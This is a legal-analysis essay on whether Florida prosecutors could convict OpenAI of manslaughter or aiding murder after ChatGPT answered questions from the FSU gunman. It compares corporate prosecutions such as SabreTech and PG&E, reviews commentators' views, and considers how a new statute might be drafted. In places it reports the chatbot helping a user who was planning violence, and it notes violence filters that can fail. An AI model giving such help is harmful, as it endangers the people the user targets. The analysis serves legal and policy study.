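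Section 784.05 of the Florida Senate's *2024 Florida Statutes* (2024) covers culpable negligence that does not kill. Exposing someone to injury is a second-degree misdemeanour, punishable by up to 60 days in jail and a $500 fine. Injuring someone is a first-degree misdemeanour, punishable by up to a year in jail and a $1,000 fine. The injury charge is more likely for the people wounded at FSU because Florida has no crime of attempted manslaughter by culpable negligence, according to a comment in the Supreme Court of Florida's *In Re: Standard Jury Instructions in Criminal Cases* (2017).

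Judges tell jurors in both kinds of case that negligence is culpable only if it is "gross and flagrant". That includes reckless disregard for human life or safety, or a lack of care so complete that jurors can presume the defendant was consciously indifferent to the consequences. For manslaughter, the defendant must also have consciously followed a course of conduct that he "must have known, or reasonably should have known," was likely to kill or seriously injure someone.

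*A.C., a Juvenile v. the State of Florida* (2025), a decision of Florida's Third District Court of Appeal, explains the extra requirement. A 14-year-old boy smeared deodorant gel on his teacher's desk and chair and on the floor nearby, and the teacher slipped and fell. The boy's lawyers argued that the state had not shown that this was likely to cause death or great bodily harm. Judge Gordo held that the state did not have to show this, because the misdemeanour refers only to "personal injury", while manslaughter involves a death and carries a far heavier sentence. Uthmeier's office represented the state and won eight days before the FSU shooting.

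In April, Uthmeier said he would look at who "should have known what." That would not be enough to convict an accomplice, but it has some basis for these charges. Prosecutors would not need to prove that a manager at OpenAI foresaw a death if any reasonable person in his position would have thought one likely. They would still need to prove much more than a civil plaintiff does. Suppose a chatbot's violence filter fails on misspelled words. A civil jury could find the company negligent if it thought it more likely than not that a careful engineer would have tested for this. If an engineer had reported that the filter was missing most plans for attacks, and a manager had left it unfixed for months to avoid delaying a launch, a criminal jury could reasonably call that gross and flagrant.

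Manslaughter by "act" and by "procurement" seem less promising for prosecutors. Procuring a killing means persuading, inducing or causing someone to commit it, and ChatGPT didn't urge Ikner to attack in any of the reported messages. Manslaughter by act doesn't require intent to kill, but it requires an intentional act that was more than negligent and that caused the death.

### Four companies and the warnings they had

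Prosecutors seldom charge companies over deaths, and the best-known trial ended in an acquittal. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto. According to Just Security, the state's theory was that Ford's executives knew about the design flaw and left it unfixed to save money. The jury did not think this amounted to recklessness. Florida's civil complaint makes a similar claim against OpenAI, alleging that it rushed a launch, but Indiana had the simpler case because nobody had started the fire deliberately.

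In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device. She later pleaded guilty, so the case never went to trial. Prosecutors had an easier target in her than in the company, and the same is true of Ikner and OpenAI.

Florida has a precedent in the case against SabreTech, a maintenance company. On 11 May 1996, ValuJet Flight 592 caught fire after leaving Miami and crashed in the Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. Its cargo included old oxygen generators, which get very hot when they go off. SabreTech had removed them from other ValuJet aircraft and sent them back without safety caps. In 1999, Miami-Dade prosecutors charged SabreTech with 110 counts of manslaughter and 110 of third-degree murder, which covers unintended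 deaths during certain felonies. Neither charge required proof of intent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Contractor Charged in Death of 110 on Valujet* (1999).

*United States of America versus SabreTech, Inc* (2001), the Eleventh Circuit's decision in a separate federal prosecution, records that ValuJet's work orders warned SabreTech of extremely high temperatures from generators that had not been used up. When a mechanic noticed that the caps were missing and asked his supervisor about it, the supervisor told him to set the generators aside and keep working. A shipping ticket later described the generators as empty. The Los Angeles Times reported testimony that the missing caps would have cost $9.16.

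No jury decided the manslaughter charges against SabreTech, so the case gives Florida no verdict to rely on. The company had gone out of business by December 2001, when it pleaded no contest to one hazardous-materials charge and the state dropped the other 220 counts. Its parent company donated $250,000 each to an air safety group and the United Way. In News On 6's *Victims' relatives critical of airline repair company's plea bargain in ValuJet crash* (2001), the prosecutor, Gary Winston, explains that a conviction would have brought only a fine that nobody would pay. OpenAI could pay a fine, so that reason for settling would not apply.

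An appeals court overturned most of the convictions in the federal case. Jurors had acquitted SabreTech of willfully breaking the rules on transporting hazardous materials but convicted it of eight counts of breaking them recklessly. The court threw out all eight because the safety rules came from a statute that punished only willful violations. Regulators added a new legal basis for some of the rules that December, too late to apply to the crash.

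SabreTech's one surviving federal conviction was for willfully failing to train employees. The company had a manual on handling hazardous materials, so it knew about the training rules, but several employees testified that they had never received the training. Its final sentence was a $500,000 fine and three years' probation, according to *SabreTech Fined $500,000 in ValuJet Crash Resentencing* (2002). Florida has subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials on violent users. The SabreTech conviction suggests that prosecutors could use written rules like these as good evidence that the company knew about a danger, which would be damaging if its staff never learned the rules.

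Scientists at Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a California utility, had warned the company. In 2018, a worn hook on a PG&E transmission tower failed and started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and destroyed nearly 14,000 homes. PG&E pleaded guilty to involuntary manslaughter over 84 of the deaths and to starting the fire unlawfully, and agreed to pay the maximum fine of $3.48 million, according to KQED's *PG&E Pleads Guilty to Involuntary Manslaughter in Deadly Camp Fire*.

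Grand jurors saw PG&E studies of worn hooks and the holes they hung from, the earliest from 1987, according to ABC10. A 2018 study concluded that the parts would wear through at 97 to 100 years old. Workers who inspected 97-year-old lines in Butte County testified that they never received those findings, and the supervisor who ordered the study said PG&E's leaders took no action on it. According to a summary of the investigation quoted by KPBS, the company showed "a callous disregard" for residents' lives and property.

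PG&E is probably the most useful of the four cases for Florida. People at PG&E knew that old hooks wear out and that the company had a lot of them, though nobody knew which hook would break or whom the fire would kill. That is closer to what OpenAI knew about its users than anything in the SabreTech case. But PG&E pleaded guilty, so no jury weighed that knowledge, and the fire started because a hook wore out, not because someone decided to start it.

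### A gunman's decision as the cause of death

Florida requires two kinds of causation, as the Supreme Court of Florida explained in *Eversley v. State* (1999). A doctor and a nurse told Etirza Eversley to take her sick baby to an emergency room. She went, saw two or three patients ahead of her and left. The baby died that night. The state first had to prove that he would have lived *but for* her failure to get him treated. Her expert put the death rate from similar pneumonia at 25%, while the state's expert put it at 1% with antibiotics. The court held that jurors had enough evidence to find that she had caused his death.

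The state must also prove *proximate cause*, a link between the conduct and the death that is close enough to justify blame. Courts ask whether the death lies outside any fair assessment of the danger the defendant created, and whether holding him responsible would be unjust for some other reason. The comments to Florida's manslaughter instruction refer trial judges to *Eversley* when causation is in dispute, so a judge in a case against OpenAI would almost certainly start there.

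Eversley still escaped the manslaughter conviction because, under the law at the time, a parent's failure to provide medical care was not culpable negligence of the kind the manslaughter statute covered. Legislators had to amend the statute to cover it. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that if an amendment was needed to cover a mother's failure to get help for a dying baby, one is also needed to cover a company's failure to read its customers' chats or call the police. Prosecutors would do better to charge OpenAI with running ChatGPT dangerously than with failing to act. Similarly, if a driver who never checks his mirrors kills a cyclist, his crime is the way he drove, even though it involved a failure to do something.

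In *Hodges v. State* (1995), Florida's Third District Court of Appeal reversed a manslaughter conviction because another person's accident was a separate cause that superseded the defendant's negligence. Jesse Hodges fired a pistol at random above and around a hostile crowd. Andre Thompson, who had also picked up a gun, dropped to the ground for cover, and his gun went off and killed his friend Creighton Miller. Miller would not have died if Hodges had kept his pistol under his shirt, but the court noted that criminal law demands a closer connection between conduct and result than a civil claim does.

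If a frightened man's accident can break the causal link, a planned massacre seems even more likely to break it. Prosecutors can answer that Hodges did not know Thompson had a gun, whereas a company that has studied how its chatbot helps violent people could hardly be surprised by a violent user. That answer addresses the danger the company created, but not whether it is fair to hold the company responsible. In *Velazquez v. State*, which Open Casebook's *The General Part* uses to introduce causation, a driver in an illegal drag race faced a charge over the death of the man he was racing. The court would not hold him responsible because the dead man had in effect killed himself by his own reckless driving. The FSU victims took no such risk, so *Velazquez* is easier for prosecutors to distinguish than *Hodges*.

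### Parents of school shooters

In 2024, separate Michigan juries convicted James and Jennifer Crumbley of involuntary manslaughter for failing to prevent a deliberate shooting by their son. Ethan, 15, killed four students at Oxford High School in November 2021 with a handgun James had bought for him four days earlier. On the morning of the shooting, a teacher found Ethan's drawing of a gun and a bleeding figure, with the words "The thoughts won't stop. Help me." The school called in his parents, showed them the drawing and urged them to get him counselling. They did not take him home, mention the new gun or look in his backpack, and he opened fire a few hours later. A judge sentenced each parent to between 10 and 15 years in prison.

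The Crumbleys argued that their son's own decision caused the deaths. Michigan's Court of Appeals sent the case to trial in 2023 because jurors could find that his attack was reasonably foreseeable from what his parents knew.

Georgia prosecutors brought a similar case against Colin Gray after a shooting killed two students and two teachers at Apalachee High School in September 2024. Police arrested Gray's 14-year-old son after the shooting. Prosecutors charged Gray with involuntary manslaughter and second-degree murder, which in Georgia covers a death caused through criminally negligent cruelty to a child. Sheriff's deputies had questioned Gray and his son in 2023 about an online threat to attack a school, and Gray later gave his son a rifle for Christmas.

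Under section 784.05 of the Florida Statutes, anyone who leaves a loaded gun within easy reach of a child under 16 commits a felony if the child then hurts or kills someone with it, unless the gun was locked away or another listed exception applies. Legislators decided in advance that the child's act does not excuse the adult. This rule would not apply to Ikner, who was 20, and the section does not mention information or software.

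The warnings to the Crumbleys were about one boy with access to one gun, and the parents could have acted on them by opening a bag. Just Security describes a similar case involving dogs instead of a shooter. Marjorie Knoller, a Californian, didn't need statistics to know that her two large dogs were dangerous, because neighbours and professionals had repeatedly told her to muzzle or train them. After about 30 incidents, the dogs killed a neighbour. A jury convicted Knoller of involuntary manslaughter and second-degree murder, though the murder verdict led to a long appeal.

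A chatbot company may know that a few of its users will plan killings this year without being able to name one of them. PG&E's guilty pleas suggest that such knowledge can be enough for a conviction, at least where the remedy is obvious. Replacing old hooks would have cost PG&E money without making electricity less useful, whereas refusing every question about guns or crowded buildings would also turn away hunters and new students with harmless questions for ChatGPT.

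The comparison with PG&E would be much fairer with a narrower remedy, such as a filter that might look for a user who asks a combination of questions like Ikner's in a single morning. If OpenAI's staff had built such a filter before April 2025 and shown that it worked, and a manager had rejected it to save money, prosecutors would have evidence comparable to the worn-hook study.

### A manslaughter charge over the FSU deaths

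Nothing public shows that this happened. The warning OpenAI published in 2023 helps prove that it knew of a general danger. But ChatGPT at times suggested a counsellor or a crisis line to Ikner, and the company had an investigations team in 2024. Jurors could consider these precautions poor without finding gross and flagrant negligence. Prosecutors would also have to decide whose negligence it was. If Florida's courts followed Massachusetts and refused to add up small failings by several employees, prosecutors would have to prove that at least one person at OpenAI was culpably negligent.

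They would then face the word "likely" in the manslaughter instruction. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users and each year one in 100 million commits a killing that its answers made possible. That is five killings a year. The company's conduct as a whole is almost certain to lead to a death, even though any particular conversation is extremely unlikely to. The instruction refers to a "course of conduct", which favours counting all the users together. But by that count, most large carmakers and brewers are also doing something likely to kill. I expect a jury would instead ask how easily the company could have reduced the risk.

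Causation is at least as difficult to establish. The state would have to prove that Robert Morales and Tiru Chabba would have survived if OpenAI had not been negligent. OpenAI's argument that the information in its answers was publicly available is strong, because an answer that Ikner could have found elsewhere in a minute may have changed nothing. The explanation of the shotgun's safety matters only if the shotgun killed someone and Ikner could not have worked out the safety without help.

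The answer about when the student union was busiest is more likely to have made a difference. If Ikner chose his time because of it, he might otherwise have gone at an hour when the two men weren't there. But he was a student at the university and could have already known when the union was busiest. He is best placed to say what difference the answer made, but his lawyers are unlikely to let him do so before his murder trial.

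Prosecutors could argue instead that a properly monitored chatbot would have cut Ikner off or led someone to alert the police. They would have to show that a reasonable system would have flagged him, that a reviewer would have understood the danger, and that the police would have found him, all in the two and a half hours between his question about media attention and the first shots. They could point to earlier messages, which might have left more time, but those were less alarming. They would also have to persuade a judge that Ikner's decision to kill did not supersede OpenAI's negligence. The Crumbley convictions help with that argument, but no one has shown that OpenAI's employees had seen anything comparable to the drawing.

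On the public evidence, a manslaughter conviction looks unlikely, though it requires fewer implausible assumptions about OpenAI's state of mind than a murder conviction does. The misdemeanour of exposing people to injury would be easier to prove, because prosecutors would not have to show that a death was likely or that anyone was hurt. But it is a second-degree misdemeanour, which prosecutors in Florida ordinarily have only one year to charge. For conduct up to the day of the shooting, that year ended four days before Uthmeier announced his criminal investigation. Prosecutors normally have two years to charge the version that covers actual injuries, so they have until April 2027. If they won convictions for injuring all six survivors on the police list, OpenAI's fines would ordinarily total at most $6,000.

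## How legal commentators judged the chances of proof

Most lawyers and scholars who commented on Florida's investigation in spring 2026 thought prosecutors would struggle to convict OpenAI. No criminal law scholar or former Florida prosecutor appears to have publicly predicted a murder conviction. Nearly all the commentary is about the FSU shooting and existing law. The September proposal got plenty of news coverage but very little legal assessment, probably because there was no bill to assess.

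### Doubts about a case under existing law

Two law professors, Matthew Tokson of the University of Utah and Brandon Garrett of Duke, spoke to the news agency AFP for a May 2026 article that The Star carried. Tokson said the case was unusual because a product "did the act of the crime". The article contrasts the case with the prosecutions of Purdue Pharma over opioids and Volkswagen over emissions, in which executives, salespeople or engineers had made choices and cut corners.

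Tokson thought a more compelling case would probably include internal documents showing that OpenAI recognised the risks and perhaps didn't take them seriously enough. He said prosecutors could in theory win without such documents, but it would be difficult in practice. These documents would suit a charge of recklessness or negligence, which AFP's experts considered most likely, better than the murder charge Uthmeier has talked about. An accomplice to murder must intend the crime, whereas a memo showing that managers disregarded a danger is evidence of recklessness. AFP added that charges of recklessness or negligence are often misdemeanours, but in Florida manslaughter by culpable negligence is a felony.

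Garrett pointed out that prosecutors must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, which could make Tokson's documents less useful to them than to civil plaintiffs. Suppose a manager wrote that a violence filter was "good enough for launch". A civil jury could decide that he probably knew the filter was dangerous, but a criminal jury would have to acquit if it saw a reasonable possibility that he meant the filter worked.

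Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar at Stanford's Hoover Institution, also expected Uthmeier to have difficulty, according to Central Florida Public Media's *Florida pushes into 'uncharted' legal territory with OpenAI probe* (2026), but his quoted remarks are about what such a case could do to users' privacy.

*Who's guilty when AI helps kill?* (Sheppard, 2026) makes the fullest argument against a conviction. Sheppard, a California defence lawyer who teaches criminal law and has represented a mass shooter, accepts that a person who gave ChatGPT's answers would be an accomplice to murder. But an accomplice must want the crime to happen, and she argues that software cannot want anything, even when it offers more help. Prosecutors would therefore have to look for a guilty person among the developers and owners. Those people could rely on *People v. Lauria*, which involved a telephone answering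 service used by prostitutes, because they have no stake in their users' crimes, and could also argue that they did not cause the deaths.

Sheppard considers whether "reckless indifference to human life" would be enough. The phrase comes from two US Supreme Court cases, *Enmund v. Florida* and *Tison v. Arizona*, about when a state may execute someone who took part in a felony but did not personally kill anyone. California later used the standard in its felony-murder rule. She concludes that it would not help prosecutors, because they would first have to show that the defendant had a guilty mind for the underlying felony. Florida prosecutors would have the same problem.

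She writes about California law, but her argument applies well to Florida because its "conscious intent" is close to the purpose that California requires. The argument is strongest for developers who had never heard of Ikner and would be much weaker for an employee who had read his plan and kept his account open. She also shows no obvious bias toward OpenAI, since she thinks the law should change so that prosecutors can rely on the "functional equivalent" of a guilty mind when a chatbot has full knowledge of a foreseeable crime and helps anyway.

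### Three signs that a company meant to help

Josh Geltzer and Jeff Habenicht, lawyers at WilmerHale, wrote the Just Security guide to AI and criminal liability. WilmerHale's notice of the guide is dated 29 January 2026, more than two months before Uthmeier announced his investigation, so the guide was not a response to the Florida case. However, their firm has a stake in the subject because it defends large companies, and OpenAI's board hired it in 2023 to investigate the events around Altman's brief removal as chief executive.

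Geltzer and Habenicht drew three signs of intent from the Backpage and FedEx prosecutions: detailed help, help that mainly serves criminals, and a business shaped around crime. No court has adopted these as a test, and one of the two cases ended without a verdict, so the signs are best treated as a guide to where to look for evidence.

The last two favour OpenAI, since most of its customers are law-abiding. The closest thing to evidence that it shaped its business around crime is an allegation in Vandana Joshi's lawsuit, quoted by Rinkerman, that OpenAI built a system that "stayed in the conversation", accepted Ikner's framing and asked follow-up questions to keep him engaged. If that is true, OpenAI shaped its business around holding people's attention. A jury might think that reckless, but the design would work the same way on users with no criminal purpose.

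The detail of ChatGPT's help is more awkward for OpenAI. But Backpage gave detailed help specifically to people selling sex, while ChatGPT gives everyone detailed, individual answers. A hunter who asks about the safety on a Remington gets the same sort of help as Ikner did, and no employee has to spend time on either of them.

How much the detail counts against OpenAI therefore depends on whether ChatGPT told Ikner anything it would not have told an ordinary user. Prosecutors could test this by asking the version he used the same questions from a new account with no history. If the answers were much the same, the detail would add almost nothing to the case for intent. If ChatGPT had tailored its answers to what Ikner had told it over the previous year, prosecutors could argue that it was helping him in particular with what he was doing. They would still have to connect that to a person at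 OpenAI. Because models often answer the same question differently, as Geltzer and Habenicht point out, prosecutors would have to ask each question many times. They could run the test only if OpenAI had kept the right version.

The guide also covers charges based on recklessness and rates the risk to developers as "currently likely low". It suggests that a conviction would probably require something like repeated, credible warnings that a model was helping with specific, imminent and serious harm, followed by a decision not to use feasible and widely recognised safeguards. Florida may require less, because culpable negligence there can cover a danger the defendant should have recognised. PG&E also pleaded guilty to manslaughter even though it did not know which of its old hooks would fail.

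Geltzer and Habenicht still see legal risk for AI companies. They distinguish a company that only creates a model from an *operator*, which also runs the chatbot and can monitor how people use it. OpenAI is an operator, so it would have a harder time arguing that it couldn't have foreseen the danger. Geltzer and Habenicht also predict that aggressive prosecutors might bring charges that require a lesser mental state than intent, partly to set a precedent for a new technology.

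### The Justice Department on neutral tools

Their guide cites a speech that Matthew Galeotti, then the acting head of the US Justice Department's criminal division, gave in Wyoming on 21 August 2025. Galeotti said that developers of "neutral tools, with no criminal intent," should generally not be held responsible when someone else misuses the tools. He added that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime", and that aiding and abetting requires a specific intent to help.

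Galeotti was talking about cryptocurrency software. Geltzer and Habenicht think the same approach would probably extend to AI, because he described the law as "technology neutral" and both technologies have lawful and unlawful uses. They conclude that federal prosecutors are less likely to charge AI developers without clear evidence of criminal intent.

Quoting the speech would do little for OpenAI's lawyers in a Florida court, because it describes how federal officials choose their cases, and Florida's prosecutors enforce state law. The speech also covers only developers without criminal intent, and the two sides would be arguing about whether OpenAI had that intent. The comparison with code is imperfect too. Someone who contributes to an open-source project usually cannot control who runs the program afterwards, whereas OpenAI runs ChatGPT itself and can close a user's account.

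Geltzer and Habenicht mention an exception in a footnote. Federal prosecutors charged Roman Storm, a developer of the cryptocurrency service Tornado Cash, under a law against unlicensed money transmitting. That law can apply to someone who knows that the money is connected to crime, even if he does not want to help the criminals. So a legislature can write a separate offence for which knowledge is enough.

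### The argument that a charge could succeed

The most confident opinion in favour of a charge comes from Uthmeier's office. "My prosecutors have looked at this," he said in April, according to Law360, and he reported their view that if a person had given ChatGPT's answers, they would be charging that person with murder. The prosecutors had presumably read more of the logs than any outside commentator, so their view deserves some weight. But Uthmeier relayed it without giving their reasons. Charging a person is also very different from convicting a company, and Uthmeier himself described the investigation of a chatbot as "uncharted territory".

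Bearing Arms' *Can AI Be an Accessory to Murder?* (2026), an opinion piece on a gun-rights website, supports the investigation. It argues that a person at the company should at least review any conversation in which a user asks explicit questions about committing a mass shooting. It also argues that someone can oppose lawsuits against gun makers and still support a case against OpenAI, because the gun lawsuits blame companies for what criminals did, while Florida would be holding OpenAI responsible for its own actions. This distinction is partly persuasive, since ChatGPT wrote the answers. But failing to review a conversation is at most negligent, so that failure doesn't explain how OpenAI could be an accomplice.

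Michelle Ramsden and Jason Loring of the law firm Jones Walker made a better legal argument on 6 May. They call proof of OpenAI's state of mind a "substantial burden" and don't predict a conviction, but they argue that automation does not automatically protect a company if the relevant knowledge "existed at the design or policy level". On that argument, prosecutors might not need an employee who watched Ikner's conversation and could instead look for someone who had decided in advance how ChatGPT would answer people like him.

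A simple case shows why this is plausible. A man sets up a telephone line with a recorded message explaining how to disable the alarm at a particular jewellery shop. He never speaks to a caller and is asleep when a burglar rings. He has still helped the burglar, and a jury could easily find that he meant to when he made the recording, because hardly anyone except a burglar would want the message.

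Florida would need a comparable decision at OpenAI to use this argument. If a manager had seen test results in which ChatGPT helped people who had announced an attack, and told engineers not to change it, jurors might infer a lot about what he was willing to cause. A policy of answering ordinary questions about guns and crowded buildings is much weaker evidence, because most people who ask them are harmless.

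Ramsden and Loring also make the prosecutors' task sound easier than it is. They treat three states of mind as if any could support a criminal charge: intending the AI to help with wrongdoing, knowing that criminals would probably use it, and deliberately disregarding obvious dangers. Only the first could make OpenAI an accomplice in Florida. They say that courts have recognised criminal liability for knowingly facilitating foreseeable violence, but they name no decision.

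Jones Walker advises clients on AI developers' criminal exposure, and its article ends by inviting readers to contact the firm about it. This business interest could lead the firm to play down the danger to its clients or to exaggerate it, since worried clients bring lawyers more work, and it is hard to say which is more likely.

Gary Rinkerman, a partner at the law firm Pierson Ferdinand and a senior fellow at a George Mason University cybersecurity centre, takes no position on whether OpenAI is guilty. In his 2026 article he expects the usual questions about state of mind, but he also sees growing interest among prosecutors in defective products and failures to warn. He cites Gree, a Chinese company whose dehumidifiers caught fire. Its American affiliate pleaded guilty to failing to tell the federal product safety regulator about the problem and was fined $500,000 as part of a $91 million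 settlement with three Gree companies. A jury convicted two executives, Simon Chu and Charley Loh, who kept selling the machines for at least six months after learning of the fires. In June 2025 a judge sentenced them to 38 and 40 months in prison.

Rinkerman offers Gree only as an illustration and does not argue that it applies to OpenAI. The illustration is useful because prosecutors had to show only that Chu and Loh knew about the hazard and failed to report it, not that they wanted a fire or knew whose house would burn. But federal law required sellers of consumer products to report such hazards immediately and made failure to report a crime. Florida's principals law contains no such duty, so Gree is a better argument for a new statute than for a prosecution under the existing one.

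### Comment on the September proposal

The little commentary available on new legislation mostly addresses it indirectly. The Independent Florida Alligator's *Who's responsible when AI goes rogue* (October 2026) discusses how the First Amendment complicates liability for crimes involving AI, a problem that would affect a new law as much as an existing one.

The closest thing to a legal argument for Uthmeier's idea, Darryl Slabe's *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (2026), appeared eleven days before Uthmeier announced the idea. Slabe, a former lawyer and policy adviser in Australia who is now a research fellow at ERA Cambridge, was writing mainly about AI agents that had broken into companies' computers, and he did not discuss Florida. He argues that the American and English rules on corporate crime both require a human with a guilty mind, which an AI system cannot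 supply.

Mihailis Diamantis proposes treating a company's AI as its employee, which Slabe calls an "elegant repair". But Diamantis would infer the company's mental state from a pattern of harmful conduct, and Slabe thinks such a pattern might be hard to prove. Florida could have the same difficulty if it relied on one man's chats. Slabe would prefer a new offence that makes the company liable for its own failure to prevent harm.

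His argument supports Uthmeier's belief that legislation is needed, but does not cover whether Uthmeier's version would work. He also warns that offences of this kind rarely produce convictions, but thinks they are worth having because they change how companies treat risk.

### Where the commentators disagree

The commentators disagree less about the law than their range of opinions suggests. Sheppard, Geltzer and Habenicht all think an accomplice must want to help the crime, and Ramsden and Loring do not directly dispute it. The open question is how much a jury may infer about intent from a decision made long before the crime by someone who had never heard of the criminal. Geltzer and Habenicht would look for choices that made a product more useful to criminals, while Ramsden and Loring would give more weight to evidence that a company knew about a danger and left the design unchanged. A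 Florida judge could largely settle this by ruling on whether such evidence is enough to go to a jury.

Some of the commentators' apparent disagreement is about facts, because they describe the conversation differently. Sheppard writes that the gunman "had made his intentions clear". The AFP article, citing the attorney general's evidence, says he asked which weapon would best suit his attack and where he could cause the most casualties. The messages reporters have quoted are less explicit. Anyone who starts from the more explicit version will naturally think a charge more likely to succeed. The full logs would show which version is accurate.

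The parties also disagree about what OpenAI knew. Joshi's complaint alleges that the company had "actual or constructive knowledge" that Ikner was using ChatGPT dangerously. Constructive knowledge means what the company should have known, which would not help a prosecutor prove intent. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a woman's lawsuit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting. OpenAI's account records and internal messages would help show whether it could have known, and whether the documents Tokson has in mind exist.

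Other commentators focus on whether a prosecution is a good idea. Volokh asks how far people want AI tools to monitor them and guess whether they are planning crimes. Ramsden and Loring expect courts to be wary of duties that would require companies to monitor users pervasively or suppress lawful speech. The worry is reasonable, but OpenAI was already scanning conversations for misuse by June 2025, when it detected the Tumbler Ridge killer's account. The practical question for its users is how much more monitoring a criminal case would lead to, and how often OpenAI would report people who had done nothing wrong.

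Jill Schiefelbein, an AI strategist who teaches at the University of South Florida, told Central Florida Public Media that she would not blame the software, just as she would not blame a carmaker when a driver commits manslaughter. Her comparison is incomplete because a chatbot, unlike a car, can answer a user's questions about where to find a crowd. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, thinks the case is "incredibly important" whatever its outcome, because it draws attention to the dangers of these systems.

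Tokson sees some practical value in a conviction, which could badly damage a company's reputation even if the sentence were modest. But he also thinks civil lawsuits might push companies to design their products more carefully, and those suits don't require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Garrett prefers regulation, which he called "a much more sensible system". A regulator could require a working violence filter before anyone was hurt, without proving what any employee was thinking.

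## How a new statute could define the mental state, and its limits

Florida's legislators could make it a crime for a company to run a chatbot without Garrett's working violence filter. They could also pass a bill that leaves prosecutors with the same burden they have now. The September proposal is vague enough to allow either. News reports use three phrases interchangeably for what it would punish, though a judge would distinguish between them. CBS News reported that Uthmeier wants penalties for companies whose AI products "aid or abet" crimes, and also that a company would be liable if its product "participates in a crime". Green's *Florida AG Uthmeier proposes criminal sanctions for AI chatbots* describes sanctions for chatbots that "facilitate or commit" crimes.

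### Two readings of the proposal

If the bill made a company guilty when its chatbot aids or abets an offence, without mentioning intent, prosecutors would still have to prove conscious intent, because judges usually assume that legislators who reuse an established legal phrase want its established meaning. Prosecutors would therefore lose the same cases as today. The bill would still be useful to Uthmeier, because any company he convicted would face suspension or a heavy fine instead of the general statute's trivial fines. However, under this wording the chatbot does the aiding, and if the chatbot must also have the intent, a court might conclude that nobody can commit the offence.

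"Participates" is much wider. A fraudster might paste an email into a chatbot, ask it to correct the spelling and send the result to a list of pensioners. The chatbot has participated in the fraud, in the ordinary sense of the word, though nobody at the company could have noticed. If participation is enough, the company is guilty, and a company with hundreds of millions of users would probably commit crimes every day. The app store that supplied the chatbot may also be guilty, because the proposal covers businesses that distribute AI products.

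Uthmeier evidently has worse conduct in mind. In a statement printed by The Capitolist, he described AI that "picks the hour, chooses the place, and walks someone through the plan". A statute could define participation to include such conduct and exclude spelling corrections. But that definition would cover only the chatbot's conduct, and legislators would still have to decide what anyone at the company has to know. FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* lists both points as unresolved.

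### A test case

One example makes the drafting options easier to compare. Imagine a chatbot company with 50 million users. Its filter flags one customer three times in two weeks for violent messages. The review team has a backlog, so nobody opens the first two flags, but a reviewer opens the third. She reads that the customer has asked which of two shopping centres is busier on Saturdays and how to reload a rifle quickly, and that he thinks the people there "have it coming". She writes in her notes that he is probably planning an attack. But company policy lets her suspend an account only if the user has named a date, so she leaves his account open. Two days later the chatbot answers his question about the busier centre's exits. The next morning he kills two people there.

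Six months earlier, the company's own tests had shown that the chatbot answered a third of dangerous questions from people who hinted at an attack. Engineers had a fix ready. Nobody at the company wanted anyone to get hurt, but the head of product read the results and postponed the fix until after a launch.

### Purpose, belief and recklessness

This company would not be guilty under a statute that kept the purpose requirement. The reviewer thought an attack was likely, but she did not want one and was following a rule. The people who wrote the rule had never heard of the customer. The requirement's one real merit is that it reserves the label of accomplice to murder for people who wanted a murder.

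New York has an offence for helpers who fall short of that. Under the New York State Senate's *Criminal facilitation in the fourth degree*, a person is guilty if, "believing it probable that he is rendering aid" to someone who intends a crime, he gives that person the means or opportunity and in fact helps him commit a felony. FindLaw's *New York Consolidated Laws, Penal Law* (2026) sets out a more serious version for helping with a class A felony, such as murder. That version is only a class C felony, so a helper like Judge Parker's indifferent gun seller would be guilty of a separate and lesser crime than the killer.

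The reviewer's note fits New York's wording almost exactly. It is less clear that her conduct does, because all she did was leave an account open. Prosecutors would answer that the company kept serving the customer after she formed her belief, and a Florida drafter could remove the doubt by making that continued service the offence. If the statute required actual knowledge of the customer's plan instead of a belief that it was probable, the company would probably not be liable, because she was not sure. On the public evidence, a company in OpenAI's position before the FSU shooting would not be liable under either version, because nobody there is known to have believed anything about Ikner.

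A Tennessee bill would have based criminal liability on what developers knew when they built a chatbot. The text printed by PPC Land (2026) made it an offence to "knowingly train artificial intelligence" to encourage or otherwise support suicide or criminal homicide. Prosecutors would not have had to identify a particular customer or killing. But "knowingly" is ambiguous here, because every developer knows that it is training a model, even though few know everything the model will say. The National Law Review objected that the bill went far beyond violence and would have made ordinary features, such as simulating a human being, a class A felony. Legislators turned the bill into a request for a study. The *Research Plan* (2026) from TACIR, the state commission conducting the study, schedules the final report for January 2027, two months before Florida's regular session.

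The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026), a bill by Senator Josh Hawley to protect minors, uses recklessness as its test. It would impose a fine of up to $250,000 per offence on anyone who offers the public a chatbot "knowing or with reckless disregard for the fact" that it solicits, induces or coerces minors to commit suicide, homicide or imminent violence. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in April, according to his office's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). A Florida version aimed at cases like Ikner's would have to be broader. Ikner was 20, and in the reported messages ChatGPT answered him without urging him to do anything, so the law would have to cover adults and answers that help a user without urging him to act.

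Reason Foundation's *The GUARD Act would sacrifice privacy and parental rights* criticises the bill's criminal standard as vague. The criticism is partly right here, despite courts' long experience with recklessness, because every large chatbot company knows that its product will sometimes help a violent person. Drafters would have to specify which danger counts, for example by requiring that the company knew of repeated failures on attack planning and had a workable fix. The head of product in the test case would meet that description. Florida can already charge conduct like his as manslaughter, but prosecutors would have to prove that it caused the deaths. A new offence could instead punish the decision to run the risk, with a penalty far above the $500 fine for exposing people to injury.

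Negligence is a lower standard than recklessness. LegiList's *SB 1815* (2026) describes another Tennessee bill, which would have made the owner of an AI system guilty of a felony if the system encouraged a suicidal person to kill himself soon, the owner "knew or reasonably should have known" that it could do so, and the owner negligently let that person use it. The state Senate removed the AI part in March before passing the rest. A law against coercive suicide followed in May, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 1951* (2026).

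### Offences based on how the company is run

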